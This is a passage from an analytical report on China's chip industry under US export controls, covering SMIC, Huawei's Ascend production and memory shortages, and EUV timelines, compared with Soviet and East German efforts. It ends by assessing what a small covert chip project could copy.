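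Some of SMIC's equipment reached it illegally. The US Commerce Department put SMIC on its blacklist in 2020, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials sent ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports 56 shipments, worth about $126 million.

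The penalty was the largest the law allowed, but it came more than three years after the last shipment. Applied Materials (2026) said it had misunderstood the rules. SMIC got dozens of shipments of implanters through an ordinary supplier, while East Germany's agents couldn't get an implanter out of Argentina.

### Huawei's shortage of memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers. The 2026 chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Nvidia is expected to produce.

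High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of where the memory for the 2026 chips comes from.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

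Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, shortly before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It considers its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative because it inferred the amount from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Some of the processors are foreign too. In 2024 Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC, and a teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC silicon. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

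Huawei designed the 950PR to work around the HBM shortage. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time. The first stage depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed, so Huawei designed the 950PR for that stage and gave it slower memory. Huawei saves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

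Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips through a single fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. A newer design is supposed to link 8,192, but distant chips would have to share connections, which could slow them down.

Software is another difficulty. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running finished models has gone better. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

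The shortage of good chips also limits the size of China's data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

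### When might China have an EUV machine?

SMIC probably can't get much beyond 5 nm without EUV. The builders of China's secret EUV prototype relied heavily on people and parts from ASML. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* names Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light sources, among the engineers Huawei is said to have recruited. A source told Reuters that the project would have been impossible without such people.

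The engineers took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, using middlemen to hide the buyer, according to TechRepublic. They are still struggling to match Zeiss's mirrors.

The Chinese government wants the EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, and Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale EUV no earlier than the late 2030s.

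Some of these dates refer to different achievements. A prototype could print one working chip years before anyone could build machines reliable enough for a factory. ASML took thirteen years to get from its early EUV tools to commercial production. The Chinese prototype was finished in early 2025, so at the same pace, commercial production would begin in 2038. China might be faster because it knows the method works, but ASML had help from suppliers that China can't use.

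Besides pursuing EUV, Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. Stacking won't reach its Ascend AI chips until 2030, and large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they run hotter and contain more defects.

### The three cases compared

| | Soviet Union | East Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About half a billion roubles a year for Western documents and single items | About 20 billion marks for research, 1981–88 | SMIC alone had revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
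| Staff | Research staff of 12 defence industries | About 21,000 research staff in three groups | More than 3,000 researchers on EUV alone |
| Time | About four decades under CoCom | Under three years from decision to sample | Seven years since the United States blacklisted Huawei |
| Imported machines | More than 2,500 major pieces in about a decade | Purchases through Toshiba, traders and agents | DUV machines bought legally, plus some illegal shipments |
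| Secrecy | Hid many of the purchases | Hid many purchases but publicised the chip | Hid the EUV project but not the industry |
| Result | Four to six years behind in 1985 | A few megabit chips at about 100 times the Western cost | AI chips three to four years behind |

The spending figures measure different things, so they don't show which country spent most. Access to machines and customers seems to explain more of the difference in results. China could buy most of its equipment openly, and its chipmakers have a large home market. Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). East Germany had neither advantage, and it could make a sample long before it could produce chips in volume.

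One reading of these cases is that embargoes only cause delay. China had no competitive AI chips of its own when the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and it now makes them by the hundreds of thousands. The restrictions helped Chinese manufacturers by forcing local customers to buy from them. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that has an interest in making the controls look futile.

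The other reading is that even a huge country with legal access to older tools can't catch up. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia's best chip is already rated about seven times as fast as Huawei's at low-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That seems too pessimistic. By Epoch AI's estimates, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. A gap as large as the Council describes is plausible only if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

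Both readings can be true, because the first is about whether a country can make useful chips and the second is about whether it can match the leader. A covert project can't match the adversary anyway. If it only needs 10,000 H100-equivalents to train a model, Huawei's 2026 output would supply that in about four days. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would provide twelve times as much computing power as the project needs. So an embargo would not necessarily stop a large country from making enough chips for one small project, although China needed a national industry to get this far.

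Buying chips has also been quicker than making them. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, three-quarters of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

### What a covert group could and couldn't copy

China's stockpiling of memory would be the easiest step to copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as much as five of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese companies hoarded. Ten thousand chips with the same amount of memory would need 50,000 stacks, less than half a percent of what China bought in a few months. But the buyer would have to purchase the memory before the takeover, when few people would see a reason to, and someone would still have to make the processors and package them with the memory.

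The project could also follow Stokes's advice and aim for chips well behind the best. East Germany needed modern components because its exports had to compete with Western ones. A project with a fixed task could accept slower chips if it had room and electricity for enough of them.

A country whose adversary controlled chip fabrication would have much more trouble getting chipmaking machines than these three countries did. All three found foreign companies willing to sell, and these companies usually had a commercial reason to test the limits of the rules. Some important equipment isn't restricted. The Dutch company Besi makes the machines for joining stacked chips that Huawei needs for its new design, and China's share of Besi's sales reached 45 percent in late 2025. An adversary that controlled the equipment makers could stop such sales without having to persuade 15 governments to agree.

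The project would also have no ordinary customers. SMIC can improve its yield by making millions of phone chips, which sell even when they are slower than foreign ones. A secret plant that needed only a few thousand wafers would finish its work, or run out of money, before its staff had gained much experience.

Secrecy would slow the work. According to TechRepublic, teams on China's EUV project don't know what other teams are doing. One team could easily spend months on a problem that another has already solved. The report Gates circulated listed excessive secrecy among the main reasons for the Soviet Union's dependence on Western technology. A covert project would need even stricter secrecy and would have a much smaller staff.

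Finally, a state's chip project can survive being discovered. China's EUV project is still running a year after Reuters exposed it. But an adversary that found a covert group's only plant could seize the equipment and the people who knew how to use it.
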